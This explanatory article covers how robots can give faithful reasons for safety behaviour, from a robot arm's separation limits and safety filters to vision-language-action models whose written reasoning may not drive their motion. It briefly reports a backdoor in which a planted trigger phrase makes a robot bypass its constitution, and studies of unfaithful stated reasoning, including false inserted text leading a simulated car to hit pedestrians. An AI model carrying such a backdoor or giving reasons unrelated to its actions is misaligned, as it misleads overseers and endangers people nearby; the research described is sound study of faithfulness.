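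To answer "Why didn't you carry on?", the arm compares the foil with the rule and finds that full speed would have left it 0.29 m short of the required separation. A faithful answer is that the arm could not have been sure of stopping in time. "I would have hit you" would overstate the danger. In the case the rule guards against, the worker and the arm together cover 0.89 m before the arm stops, 1 cm less than the distance between them. Carrying on would have used up nearly all of the 0.30 m allowance for intrusion and measurement error.

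A worker who asks "Why didn't you stop?" is comparing slowing down with stopping. The answer comes from the same trace, which shows that the arm needs only about 0.66 m at its reduced speed and has 0.24 m to spare.

To answer "What if I step back?", the arm replaces 0.9 m with the proposed distance. A step of 20 cm takes her to 1.10 m, which is still too close for full speed, but 30 cm takes her to 1.20 m, which is far enough. If she leans in by 30 cm, she will be 0.60 m away and the arm will stop.

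These answers hold only while everything else stays the same. Suppose the next part is heavier and lengthens the braking time from 0.3 s to 0.4 s. The arm will then need 1.40 m at full speed, so it would slow down again for a worker who had stepped back to 1.20 m on its advice. The distance is also measured between the nearest points of her body and the arm, so it changes as the arm moves. Before the robot tells her that 30 cm is enough, it should check its next few planned movements as well as its present position.

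### When a filter makes the smallest correction

Many newer controllers use a safety filter, which checks the planned motion and changes it if necessary, rather than choosing from a short list of behaviours such as slowing or stopping. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) divide a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates the proposed motion, a fallback that keeps the robot safe, and a method of intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback only when the robot reaches the edge of what is safe. Their decisions are simple to explain, because either the plan or the fallback was in control, but the switching can make the motion jerky. Other filters compute the safe motion closest to the planned one. The arm may then slow by 4% or bend its path by a few centimetres, and the motion the worker sees is the result of both the task and the safety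 rule.

The usual tool for this is a control barrier function. It gives the robot's safety margin as a single number, which is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The barrier condition restricts how fast the margin may shrink. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, give a simple version for robots and machines that update their commands in steps:

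next margin ≥ (1 − *s*) × present margin

The designer sets *s* between 0 and 1. At 1, the filter only keeps the margin from falling below zero, so it intervenes late and sharply. Smaller values make it intervene earlier and more gently.

For example, suppose the arm's margin is the actual distance minus the 1.19 m it needs at full speed, and that it updates 500 times a second with *s* at 0.01. The margin may then shrink by at most 1% of its current value per step. If the worker walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards her at 1.0 m/s, they close by 5.2 mm per step. The filter therefore starts to slow the arm when the margin falls to 0.52 m, which is when she is 1.71 m away. If she stands still, they close by only 2 mm per step, and the slowdown starts at 1.39 m.

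In both cases the arm slows before she comes within 1.19 m, because the gap is closing too fast for the margin that is left. "You are inside my 1.19 m limit" would therefore be false, as would an explanation citing any other fixed distance. A worker who hears only a distance will soon notice that it keeps changing.

Parma and colleagues use a more elaborate margin. Their filter predicts how close the person and the robot would come if the robot braked now, and subtracts a fixed allowance. They compared two such filters with a conventional controller that stays on its path and can only change speed. In a 15,000-second simulation, the conventional arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and finished 41 laps of its task. The filter that could leave the path freely finished 994 laps, but it made large detours. Parma and colleagues warn that these could cause collisions with nearby equipment or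 confuse the operator. Their other filter keeps the arm within a set distance of its planned path. People beside a robot with such a filter will therefore want to know why it swerved as well as why it slowed.

### Finding the binding constraint

A filter may apply a hundred or more constraints at once. The filter by Parma and colleagues has one for every relevant pair of points on the person and the robot. Its camera system tracks 18 points on the person's body. With six points on the robot's arm, that makes 108 pairs, and the arm's joints have their own limits. Most of these constraints have no effect at any given moment. A constraint is binding if it makes the robot depart from its planned motion.

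The first check is whether the filter changed the motion, so the trace must include both the planned and the executed motion. If they match, the arm is slow because its task plan is slow, and any safety reason would be made up. If they differ, the robot can separately recompute the motion with one constraint left out at a time and see whether the result is closer to the plan. As a shortcut, the software that computes the filtered motion usually gives each constraint a number called a multiplier. A multiplier above zero normally means that loosening the constraint would bring the motion closer to the plan. However, multipliers are a poor way to rank reasons because their size depends on the units of each constraint.

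Leaving out one constraint at a time can go wrong when two constraints do the same job. If both of the worker's hands are equally close to the gripper, leaving out either one changes nothing, and the test suggests that neither hand matters. The robot should therefore group the constraints by cause first, so that every point on one worker counts as a single reason. It can then leave out a whole cause at a time. What it should report depends on the result:

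| Result of the test | Example | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Only one cause makes a difference | A blocked view limits the arm to 0.25 m/s, and a worker at 0.9 m would limit it to 0.65 m/s | The blocked view, then the worker as the limit that will remain |
| Removing either cause would help | A worker on one side and a fixture on the other leave the arm no way round | Both, adding that it is enough for one of them to move |
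| Removing one cause alone would not help | Two workers stand equally close | Both, adding that both have to step back |

In the blocked-view example, a message that mentioned only the forklift would be accurate, but the worker would then expect full speed as soon as the forklift left. When the arm sped up only part of the way, she would conclude that something else was wrong. Comparing the causes is easy here because each sets a top speed and the robot follows the lowest. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning* shows that limits on contact force also translate into a top speed, so they can be compared in the same way. The trace should keep every active cause even if the message names only one.

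Sometimes no motion satisfies all the constraints, for instance because sensor data arrived late or something suddenly blocked the path. The controller by Parma and colleagues then stops searching and brakes as hard as the motors allow. Because there is no binding constraint to name, the robot should record a separate kind of event: "I could not find a safe way to continue, so I stopped." All these methods depend on constraints that someone has written down, and a decision from a learned model may not have any.

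### Linking the rule to its purpose

The trace can show that the worker was 0.9 m away and that the arm needed 1.19 m, but not what that distance is for. The controller would behave the same way if the limit were there to protect a fragile part from draughts. Engineers settled the limit's purpose when they assessed the installation's risks, so someone has to link that purpose to the rule before the robot starts work.

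WHY relied on the same kind of preparation. Its designers gave each Advisor a short rationale in plain words, which the robot inserted into its sentences. For an industrial robot, much of the material already exists. The contents list of ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025) has separate clauses for risk assessment and for safety functions, the parts of the control system that each reduce a particular risk. According to Hartmann and colleagues, an annex to ISO 10218-1 lists each of the robot's safety functions with its trigger and intended result. ISO 10218-2 requires the handbook to state what each function is intended to do, its response times and its settings. An intended result such as "the robot stops" is not a purpose, because it leaves out the harm being prevented. That has to come from the hazard in the risk assessment.

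For the arm, the links could look like this:

| Hazard | Safety function | Limit | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moving arm strikes someone who steps towards it | Speed and separation monitoring | 1.19 m at 1.0 m/s, 0.66 m at 0.25 m/s | "So that I can stop before I touch you if you step towards me" |
| The arm strikes someone its sensors could not see | Slowing when the view is poor | Visibility confidence of at least 0.6 | "So that I am already moving slowly if someone appears from behind what is blocking my view" |
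| The arm starts moving while someone is within reach | Restart interlock | No restart until someone resets the arm from outside its reach | "So that I cannot start while you are working next to me" |

The 0.6 comes from the construction robot of Xu and colleagues. Each limit needs an identifier, which the trace stores whenever the limit is active. To answer a question, the robot takes the trigger and the rule from the trace, then uses the identifier to look up the purpose and adds it to the answer.

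These links can go out of date. If a technician changes the arm's speed or moves the workbench, the limit may no longer serve its recorded purpose. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 standard requires checksums for the settings of safety functions. A checksum is a short code calculated from the settings that changes if any of them changes. If the designers store the checksum with the purposes, the robot can detect a mismatch and give only the trigger and the rule until someone has reviewed the link.

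Some limits are hard to link to a single harm. Hartmann and colleagues note that the standard defines a "reduced speed" of at most 250 mm/s, the same as the arm's lower speed in the example. An engineer may have chosen this speed because it prevents a particular injury, or because it was the figure in the standard. In the second case, "the standard requires it" would be a true answer to why the limit exists, but it would not help the worker predict anything. Whoever fills in the table should ask what harm the standard's figure addresses and leave the purpose blank if nobody knows, because a purpose invented later would be no more faithful than an invented trigger.

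Even a correct purpose is true only if the person approaches below a certain speed. When the arm is 1.19 m from the worker and moving at full speed, it needs 0.25 m to react and brake, which leaves 0.94 m between them. The arm takes 0.4 s to stop, so someone running at it faster than 2.35 m/s would reach it while it was still moving, even if every measurement were perfect. The purpose in the table is accurate because it says "if you step towards me". The assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s should be recorded with it so that nobody later shortens the sentence to "I will always stop before I touch you".

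## When the decision comes from a learned model

Some newer robots run on a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a network trained on text and images from the internet, then train it further on recordings of robots at work. If such a robot keeps a plastic bowl off a hot stove, its software may contain no rule about plastic or stoves. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody set any of them to represent the fact that plastic melts. In that case, the robot has no active constraint or limit to cite as its reason.

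Some of these models write a short text before they act. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, DeepThinkVLA, which controls robot arms. Its text names the objects in the scene and the next motion. The model then outputs ten motor commands, observes the scene again and writes a new text.

Such a text looks like a ready-made explanation. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out the process in a form equivalent to this:

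p(text, action | scene) = p(text | scene) × p(action | text, scene)

The model first produces text from the scene, then produces an action from both the text and the scene. Because the action can depend directly on the scene, the model might choose the same action regardless of the text, so the text may not give the real reason for the action.

### Physical and semantic safety

The arm at the workbench slows because the worker is too close for its speed. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, call this physical safety, which means keeping the robot and its surroundings out of unsafe physical states. Semantic safety means following common-sense constraints that depend on what objects are and how people use them, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and not leaving a blanket on a space heater.

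No sharp line separates the two. A hazard is more semantic when judging it depends more on context and the harm takes longer to follow. A plastic bowl on a cold stove harms nobody until someone turns the stove on, perhaps an hour later, and position alone doesn't distinguish it from a steel bowl.

Sinha and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every such constraint, which is presumably much of the appeal of a model that has learned common sense from its training data. But the robot can then name a trigger ("the stove is hot") and a purpose ("so that the bowl doesn't melt"), but no rule like the arm's 1.19 m. It may also have no record showing that the trigger or the purpose affected its motion.

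### Where the stated reason comes from

Text that the model writes before acting can influence the motion, because the part of the model that chooses the action can use it as input. Whether the text does influence the motion varies by model, and only experiments can determine this.

An explanation written after the robot moves cannot have caused the motion, even if the same model wrote it. It is only as reliable as the record it is based on. A language model that rewords a safety controller's decision trace can pass on a true reason. If the model has only camera footage, its explanation is a guess, much like one from a person watching the robot.

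Developers can also give a model a written list of safety principles, sometimes called a constitution, so that the robot can quote a rule that a person wrote. But the list affects the robot's motion through the same network as every other input, so the robot may have a rule against an action and still be wrong when it says it stopped because of that rule. Sinha and colleagues describe how an attacker could plant a trigger phrase in a model's training data that later makes the robot bypass its constitution, even though the constitution's text is unchanged.

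Benchmarks of safety knowledge don't close this gap. Sinha and colleagues include question-answering benchmarks among the ways to evaluate robot safety, and cite Sermanet and colleagues on robot constitutions and semantic safety. A correct answer about knives and children shows only that a model can produce the right words. Some evidence from driving suggests that good answers are a poor guide even to good reasoning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tested models on questions about cause and effect on the road, and the models' ranking on answers did not predict their ranking on reasoning.

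The remaining source is the model's internal activity. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to match patterns in this activity to concepts. A pattern that appears whenever a child is in view shows only that the model registers the child. If suppressing the pattern makes the robot hand over a knife it would otherwise have kept, researchers have evidence that the pattern affects the robot's motion. A person still has to put the pattern into words, and may mislabel it. Sinha and colleagues describe this work as nascent in robotics, so for now it is more useful to engineers than to someone standing beside the robot.

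### Whether the written reasoning determines the motion

Sinha and colleagues use the term "reasoning-action misalignment" for two problems. A robot's actions may contradict its stated plan, or it may do the right thing for the wrong internal reason. Comparing the stated plan with the robot's actions can reveal only the first problem.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison in simulated driving. The intention stated by a model called ORION agreed with its commanded change of speed in 74–100% of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. The researchers then replaced ORION's text and kept everything else the same. Text that ORION had earlier written while braking shortened the distance it planned to travel over the next three seconds by an average of 0.44 m. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.43 m, and the repeated word "depicts" shortened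 it by 0.85 m. The text therefore affected the motion, but apparently not through its meaning. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that ORION's words and motion agreed because both responded to the same images.

This result also limits what cutting the reasoning short can show. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures faithfulness by making a robot model act after only part of its text and comparing that action with the one it takes after the full text. A large difference shows that the action depends on the rest of the text, but repeating "depicts" also made a large difference.

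Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from Nvidia, responded to the meaning of its text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead shortened the distance it planned to travel over two seconds by 0.39 m, while text calling for acceleration added 0.08 m. When Nguyen and colleagues kept the nonexistent car in the text throughout a run, the vehicle covered 20.1 m less in 5.9 seconds. Yet when it approached a stopped car, its text and motion agreed in only 13% of cases. Alpamayo tended to brake early, and its text still called for braking after the vehicle had slowed to a crawl. Judged by agreement alone, ORION would have seemed the more faithful model.

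Nguyen and colleagues treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits because the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which probably made it rely on its text more than usual. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the same model in a different simulator, using an Nvidia dataset. They trained a second model to spot errors in Alpamayo's reasoning as it was written and steer Alpamayo towards better text. The share of reasoning that another AI model judged correct rose from 75.9% to 90.0%. In the 300 clips that Alpamayo had handled worst, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Across all 888 clips, they fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be due to chance.

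*CausalDriveBench* reports the opposite for a single scene. When its researchers replaced Alpamayo's text with rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres, the planned path did not change. Both findings can be right if the text affects the model's driving in some scenes but not others. Nguyen and colleagues saw something like this when they put obstacles on the simulated road and inserted text saying the road was clear. The vehicle stopped every time without the false text. When the text was inserted, the vehicle acted on it and hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

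The link between what the model writes and what the robot does looks weaker for robot arms. Karnik and colleagues checked whether DeepThinkVLA's gripper moved as described in the model's text. After a stated intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved the right way in 9.0% of cases, the wrong way in 14.9%, and by no more than 2 mm in the rest. The large share without movement may overstate the problem, since a robot can reasonably write that it will grasp a pot several steps before its gripper gets there. Such a delay explains the release results less well, because the gripper closed after 23.7% of stated intentions to release and opened after only 8.7%.

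They also replaced the robot's text across 100 simulated tasks. The robot succeeded in 86% of the tasks with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text at all. The differences from the 86% were all small enough to be due to chance.

Trinh and colleagues nevertheless found a clear effect in the same model. When they changed the names of objects in its text, success fell from 97.3% to 76.5%. When they gave the robot a wrong instruction, success fell to 11.5%, but supplying the text it would have written for the correct instruction raised success to 59.3%. These tasks all used one scene with ten possible goals, so the robot could not tell from the image what to do. On three other groups of tasks, changing the names lowered success by only 3 to 6 percentage points. The text seems to matter most when the image doesn't show which goal to pursue. That is discouraging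 for many safety explanations, because the reason for caution is often visible, and a robot whose camera shows a child can react to the child without relying on its text.

Training can make a model's stated reasoning more consistent with its motion. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model when each stage of its reasoning fitted the next, from the scene through the justification to the planned path. On about 20,000 unfamiliar driving scenes, the model passed all their checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. They point out that a faithful model would pass every check, but that a model can also pass without using the text to compute its motion.

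*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to select robot motions that match a written plan. The robot's model writes the plan and proposes up to ten motions, a simulator predicts where each would lead, and a separate model checks the predicted outcomes against the plan. The robot executes the first motion that passes, so the plan helps determine what the robot does. This raised success by up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar tasks. The method doesn't reveal why the model wrote that plan, and a real robot would need a good enough simulation of the room it is in.

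### Changing one factor at a time

When a robot gives a cause for its decision, people can test the explanation without examining the model, by changing the circumstances and seeing what the robot does. Suppose an adult asks a home robot for a kitchen knife and it replies, "I won't hand you the knife because a child is near." If that is the true reason, the robot should hand over the knife once the child is gone. While the child is near, it should still refuse if a detail it didn't mention changes, such as the colour of the adult's shirt.

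A tester can check this in simulation, or with a blunt replica and a child who stays well out of reach. These models may act differently in the same scene, so the tester needs to run each condition repeatedly.

| What the tester changes | Result if the stated reason is true | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The robot refuses almost every time | The decision is partly chance |
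| The child leaves | It hands over the knife | It refuses knives in general, or something else in the scene stops it |
| The adult's clothes, the lighting or the wording of the request | It still refuses | A detail it did not cite affects the decision |
| A spoon replaces the knife | It hands over the spoon | The child's presence stops every handover |

If the robot refuses to hand over the knife in 19 of 20 runs with the child present, but in only 2 of 20 after the child has left, the child's presence clearly matters. If it still refuses in 18 of 20 after the child has left, the child made little or no difference, however sensible the robot's explanation sounded. Twenty runs are enough to show that a stated reason is plainly false, but not that a behaviour is dependable. Even a robot that refuses in all 20 could still hand over the knife about 14% of the time (the upper 95% confidence limit).

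Researchers have begun to run similar tests on driving models. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that the model's reasoning singled out, then checks whether the reasoning and the planned path change. Foutter and colleagues instead used an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5 responded appropriately in its text in 16.9% of cases and in its planned path in 15.4%, but did both in only 4.6%. The model they had trained for consistency did both in 7.6%, so the difference between the models is probably five scenes versus three. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, which may partly explain the low scores. A tester who edits the child out of a camera image could run into the same problem.

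Changing details that a model's explanation leaves out can reveal causes nobody thought to ask about. The driving models in *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) received written figures for the vehicle's own motion along with the images. Adding a sideways offset to the velocity figures made the models plan a swerve while the vehicle was standing still, even though their reasoning about the scene was correct. A test that varied only the objects named in the reasoning would have missed this cause.

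The test can also reject a true reason. If the child's presence and the adult's standing on a ladder are each enough to make the robot refuse, removing only the child doesn't change the decision. As with the two workers standing equally close to the arm, the tester has to remove the causes together as well as separately.

Removing the child tests whether the child caused the robot to refuse. Testing whether the robot's sentence about the child affects its motion requires rewriting the sentence. A robot might refuse because of the child and separately write that reason, without the sentence influencing what it does. Its explanation would still be faithful, which is what matters to the adult. But an engineer who hopes to correct the robot by editing its text would still need to test whether replacing the text changes the robot's motion.

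The robot can't run this test while someone waits for an answer, so developers have to run it beforehand on the kinds of scenes where the robot will give that reason. They also have to repeat it whenever they retrain the model. Passing the test supports the reason as a general explanation, but a particular refusal may still have had another cause.

### Keeping the safety layer's reasons separate

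Despite the results of these experiments, a robot with a learned model can still give trustworthy reasons for its safety decisions if a separate controller checks the model's motions. Suppose the arm at the workbench uses a vision-language-action model to choose its motions, and the same speed and separation controller as before checks each one. When the worker comes within 0.9 m and the controller slows the arm, the controller's decision trace still gives the true reason, regardless of how the model chose the motion or what it wrote beforehand.

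The controller can explain only its own interventions. If the model declines to put a plastic tray on a hotplate, the controller has changed nothing and has no reason to record. The robot should therefore label the two kinds of reason differently:

- "The safety controller slowed the arm because you are 0.9 m away and full speed needs 1.19 m."
- "The task model refused. The reason it gave, which has not been checked, is that the tray would melt."

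If developers have run the change-one-factor test on that kind of refusal, the label can report the result instead. Without a label, the worker could not tell a measured limit from a sentence that may have had no effect on the decision.

This arrangement also eases a trade-off that Nguyen and colleagues identify. If a model's text controls its motion, the text explains the motion more faithfully, but errors in the reasoning also carry over into the motion. Making the motion independent of the text prevents this, but leaves the model with poor explanations. With a separate controller, the text can influence the motion, but only within limits that the text cannot change.

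Developers can also move some semantic hazards into the rule-based layer. In *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025) build an explicit model of what can go wrong in places such as a household or a lunar habitat. Their software lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and their possible consequences. It then poses questions to the team about whether each action's preconditions and expected results will hold, and about weaknesses in the model. In their trials, ChatGPT suggested additions and a person kept two to five at each stage. A robot could cite a rule from this process, such as "no knives while a child is within two metres", as a specific reason for its decision.

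Such rules cover only the hazards that someone has thought of, and the layer still has to recognise a child. It would probably use a learned detector for that, so it can faithfully report only that the detector registered a child within two metres. If the detector mistook a large doll for a child, the report would still correctly explain why the robot kept the knife, and the adult could see at once what had gone wrong.

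## Choosing how general the reason should be

Even for a simple slowdown, the decision trace can hold a dozen true facts, and the robot has to choose which to tell, because each one takes attention from someone who is trying to work. A more general reason is usually shorter and helps in more situations, but it may not answer the worker's question. If the worker at 0.9 m asks why the arm didn't carry on at full speed, "I slow down to protect people" doesn't help, because she thought carrying on was safe. The arm could instead list its speed, its reaction and braking times, her assumed walking speed and the measurement margins. That would answer her question, but she would probably stop listening before the end.

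### Finding the fewest facts that answer the question

*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) treats the choice as a search problem. The robot searches for the smallest set of facts that shows a person why the behaviour she expected would not have worked.

The robot plans with a model of its task, which contains the facts that can be true or false, the actions, the starting situation and the goal. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow. The person's mental model is a simplified version with some facts missing. Removing a fact also removes every condition that mentions it, so every plan that works in the full model also works in the simplified one, and usually others do too. In one example, a Mars rover can take a rock sample only if its battery is above 75%.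 An operator who doesn't know this expects the rover to drive straight to the rock, and is puzzled when it goes back to its base to recharge.

If *n* facts might be missing from the person's mental model, it could be any of 2ⁿ models. Sreedharan and colleagues arrange these models in a lattice, a diagram in which each step up removes one fact. The robot's full model is at the bottom, and the mental model of someone who knows none of these facts is at the top.

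The robot doesn't know where in the lattice the person is, but it can use her foil to narrow down the possibilities. She presumably wouldn't expect something her own mental model rules out, so the robot can discard every model in which the foil fails. It then looks for an explanation that works for the remaining models with the most facts missing. That explanation also works for someone who knows more, because extra facts can only rule out more behaviour.

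In this method, an explanation is a set of facts that makes every foil fail once the person adds them to her mental model. The robot looks for the set that makes the fewest changes to that model. A fact that affects many actions counts as more changes than one that affects a single action.

In the arm example, the foil is "carry on at full speed", and the worker may not know three facts: people may step forward, the arm needs distance to brake, and the camera has a blind spot. The table uses the earlier clearance calculation but leaves out the worker's movement or the arm's braking when she doesn't know about it.

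| What the worker knows | Clearance this implies at full speed | Does full speed seem safe at 0.9 m? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither that people may step forward nor that braking takes distance | 0.40 m | Yes |
| Only that people may step forward | 0.56 m | Yes |
| Only that braking takes distance | 0.55 m | Yes |
| Both | 1.19 m | No |

Each row covers two mental models, because the blind spot makes no difference while the worker is in plain view. Her foil is therefore compatible with six of the eight models. The robot plans for the model that is missing all three facts, but it only has to supply two of them, leaving out the blind spot: "You might step towards me, and I need some distance to stop." If it knows that she has already learned about braking, it can just say "You might step towards me."

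The two-fact answer is nearly the same as the arm's purpose. A general reason can therefore answer a specific question if it contains the facts the person was missing. "I slow down to protect people" doesn't answer the question because it contains neither fact.

### Why the search can be hard

The robot can try all eight combinations of three facts, but 30 facts have more than a billion combinations. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed explanation quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one without the computing time growing extremely fast as problems get larger.

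The proof uses a problem called set cover. One example is choosing the fewest radio masts that together reach every town. If the masts are facts and the towns are foils, the task is to find the fewest facts that together rule out every foil. A fast method for finding the smallest explanation would therefore also solve set cover, which is NP-complete.

The researchers tried three ways of searching:

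- An exhaustive search always finds the cheapest explanation.
- A guided search, based on a standard method called A*, first tries the sets of facts that look cheapest to complete.
- A greedy search repeatedly adds the fact with the lowest cost per foil that it rules out, and stops when no foils are left.

They tested these on 30 problems in each of five standard planning domains. With four foils per problem, the greedy explanations required 1–7% more changes to the listener's mental model than the smallest possible explanations. The greedy search took an average of 5 to 49 seconds, depending on the domain, compared with 9 to 204 seconds for the exhaustive search. In the rover problems, telling the listener every missing fact would have meant about 193 changes to her mental model, whereas the smallest explanation needed 11.

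The paper states that the greedy algorithm's explanation costs at most ln *k* times the minimum, where *k* is the largest number of foils that one fact rules out. This can't be right for small *k*, because ln 2 is less than 1 and no explanation can cost less than the minimum. The usual bound for this algorithm is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which is about 2.1 when *k* is 4.

The difficulty comes from having to rule out many foils at once. When the researchers gave the robot only one foil, a single fact was enough in every problem. A worker's single question about the arm is therefore much easier to answer than the proof suggests.

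The greedy search can fail for the arm, though, because it relies on a group of facts ruling out only the foils that its members rule out individually. That holds in the paper's planning problems, where each added fact brings a condition that a foil either meets or doesn't. But the arm's rule adds distances together, so neither "people may step forward" nor "braking takes distance" is enough on its own to rule out full speed, and the search would have nothing to pick. A designer can fix this by combining the two into one fact, "someone may step forward while the arm is braking", or by having the robot test pairs of facts as well.

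### How the question reveals what someone knows

Sreedharan and colleagues also demonstrated the method on a robot that puts away groceries. It can't place a jar of sugar on a high shelf, so it plans to ask a person to finish the job. When a novice asks why it doesn't do the job alone, the robot answers that it can't reach. An expert suggests gripping the jar low down, and the robot tells her that this would make its arm hit the table. The expert gets a more detailed answer because her suggestion already takes reach into account.

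A robot arm can choose how general its reason should be from the wording of a worker's question, without asking about her expertise. If she asks "Why not 0.8 m/s, since the load is light?", she has shown that she knows about speed limits and loads, so the arm can answer with numbers. A question like "Why are you slow?" reveals little about what she knows.

### When the worker believes something false

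The method assumes that the person's mental model is incomplete but contains nothing false. Sreedharan and colleagues leave false beliefs for future work. For example, the worker might think the arm slows down to cool its motors. If the robot tells her only that she might step forward and that braking takes distance, she may conclude that the arm slows both for her safety and to cool its motors, and expect it to speed up after it has been idle.

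The robot can detect some of these errors. A simplified model permits everything the full one does, so a worker whose mental model is merely incomplete may be surprised that the arm slows, but she won't think it impossible. If she says "It can't change speed in the middle of a move", she believes something false, and the robot has to correct that belief as well as add facts.

An earlier approach by Chakraborti and colleagues, called model reconciliation, changes the person's mental model, for example by removing a false belief, until the robot's plan looks like the best one. The robot has to know the person's mental model beforehand. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) describes an experiment that tested whether people given such explanations could tell the best plans from merely adequate ones.

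The 2018 lattice paper did not test its method with users. *Hierarchical Contrastive Explanations for Robot Human Communication* lists later uses of the same idea, such as explaining why a robot found a task unsolvable and working out what to ask a robot whose software is a black box. These uses extend the method but don't address false beliefs. The installer could ask a few workers why they think the arm slows down, and write a correction for each common mistake.

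### Weighing information against complexity

The lattice method counts facts, but people can also simplify by grouping. A worker doesn't need to distinguish 1.3 m from 1.4 m if the arm behaves identically at both. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, use a method from information theory to find good groupings. It chooses the description that maximises

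I(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* × I(*X*; *Z*)

where *X* is the situation in full detail, *Y* is what the person needs to predict, and *Z* is the simplified description that she receives. I(*Y*; *Z*) is the informativeness of the description, meaning how many bits it carries about what she needs to predict. I(*X*; *Z*) is its complexity, meaning how many bits it carries about the detailed situation. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The number *β* sets the price of complexity, so a higher value produces a simpler description.

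For example, suppose the worker is equally likely to be at any of eight distances from the arm, from 0.2 m to 1.6 m in steps of 0.2 m. The arm stops when she is at one of the nearest three, slows at the next two, and runs at full speed at the other three. With *β* at 0.5, five possible descriptions of her distance score as follows.

| Description | Complexity (bits) | Informativeness (bits) | Score |
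|---|---|---|---|
| All eight distances | 3.00 | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Three zones: stop, slow, full speed | 1.56 | 1.56 | 0.78 |
| Two zones, divided at 1.19 m | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Two zones, divided halfway at 0.9 m | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| One zone: "near the arm" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three zones predict the arm's behaviour as well as the eight distances do, with about half the complexity. The two ways of dividing the space into two zones are about equally complex, but dividing it at 1.19 m gives more information because the arm's behaviour changes there.

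If *β* is above 1 in this example, every description except the single zone scores below zero, so the method would give the worker no useful information. Sanneman and colleagues suggest setting a maximum acceptable workload and finding the most accurate description within it. For a safety message, it seems better to decide first how accurate the worker's predictions need to be, then look for the simplest description that makes them that accurate.

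The study measured distortion instead of informativeness. Distortion is the average squared error when someone predicts *Y* from the description, so large errors count for more than small ones. It treats overestimates and underestimates alike, although a worker who underestimates the clearance the arm needs by 30 cm is in more danger than one who overestimates it by 30 cm.

### What happened when people used the groupings

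Sanneman and colleagues tested these ideas in two online experiments, each with 45 participants after exclusions. *Y* was a reward, the numerical score a robot uses to judge how desirable a situation is. In one experiment, rewards were assigned to squares on a 5 × 5 grid, and participants saw a heat map that grouped the squares into between one and eight regions. In the other, rewards were assigned to colours. Some groupings were based on the rewards and others on something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position. This let the researchers vary distortion and complexity separately.

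Participants then ranked items by reward, drew the path they thought would collect the most reward, and rated their workload on a standard questionnaire. The table gives the correlations, which range from −1 to 1.

| Rewards | Ranking accuracy and distortion | Path quality and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random across the grid | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Falling with distance from one square | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
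| Changing smoothly with colour | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Changing in steps with colour | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

Workload rose significantly with complexity in both experiments when the researchers pooled the data within each one and allowed for differences between people. The evidence that misleading groupings harm understanding is stronger, although the highest correlations may partly reflect how easily participants could read the ranking directly off the heat map. Drawing a path is closer than ranking to what a worker does when she uses a reason to decide where to stand.

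In the colour experiment, path quality was not clearly linked to distortion. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that some participants guessed good paths, and that others struggled because the heat map was separate from the grid they drew on. A worker who hears "1.19 m" and has to find that distance on the floor could have the same problem.

These participants had no time limit and no robot beside them, so the experiments don't show how much complexity a worker can handle during a shift. But they suggest that a simple grouping is useful only if it matches the robot's behaviour. "Stay behind the yellow line" is simple, but if the line is straight and the arm swings outwards, the rule treats places that need different precautions as the same.

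### Full information compared with simplified information

In a 2021 paper, Sanneman and Shah planned a broader comparison of ways to explain a reward function, the formula a robot uses to score situations. The simplest reward functions multiply each feature, such as distance or time, by a weight and add the results. Sanneman and Shah listed six types of explanation, which would have rough counterparts for the arm.

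| Type of explanation | What the person receives | Rough counterpart for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Every feature and its weight | Every safety limit and its value |
| Subset | The most important features | The limit that is slowing the arm now |
| Abstraction | Features combined into broader concepts | "Stopping distance" in place of speed, load and braking time |
| Demonstration | The best and worst courses of action | Recordings of a safe and an unsafe approach |
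| Summary of behaviour | Actions in the situations where a mistake would cost most | Recordings of the arm responding to people reaching in |
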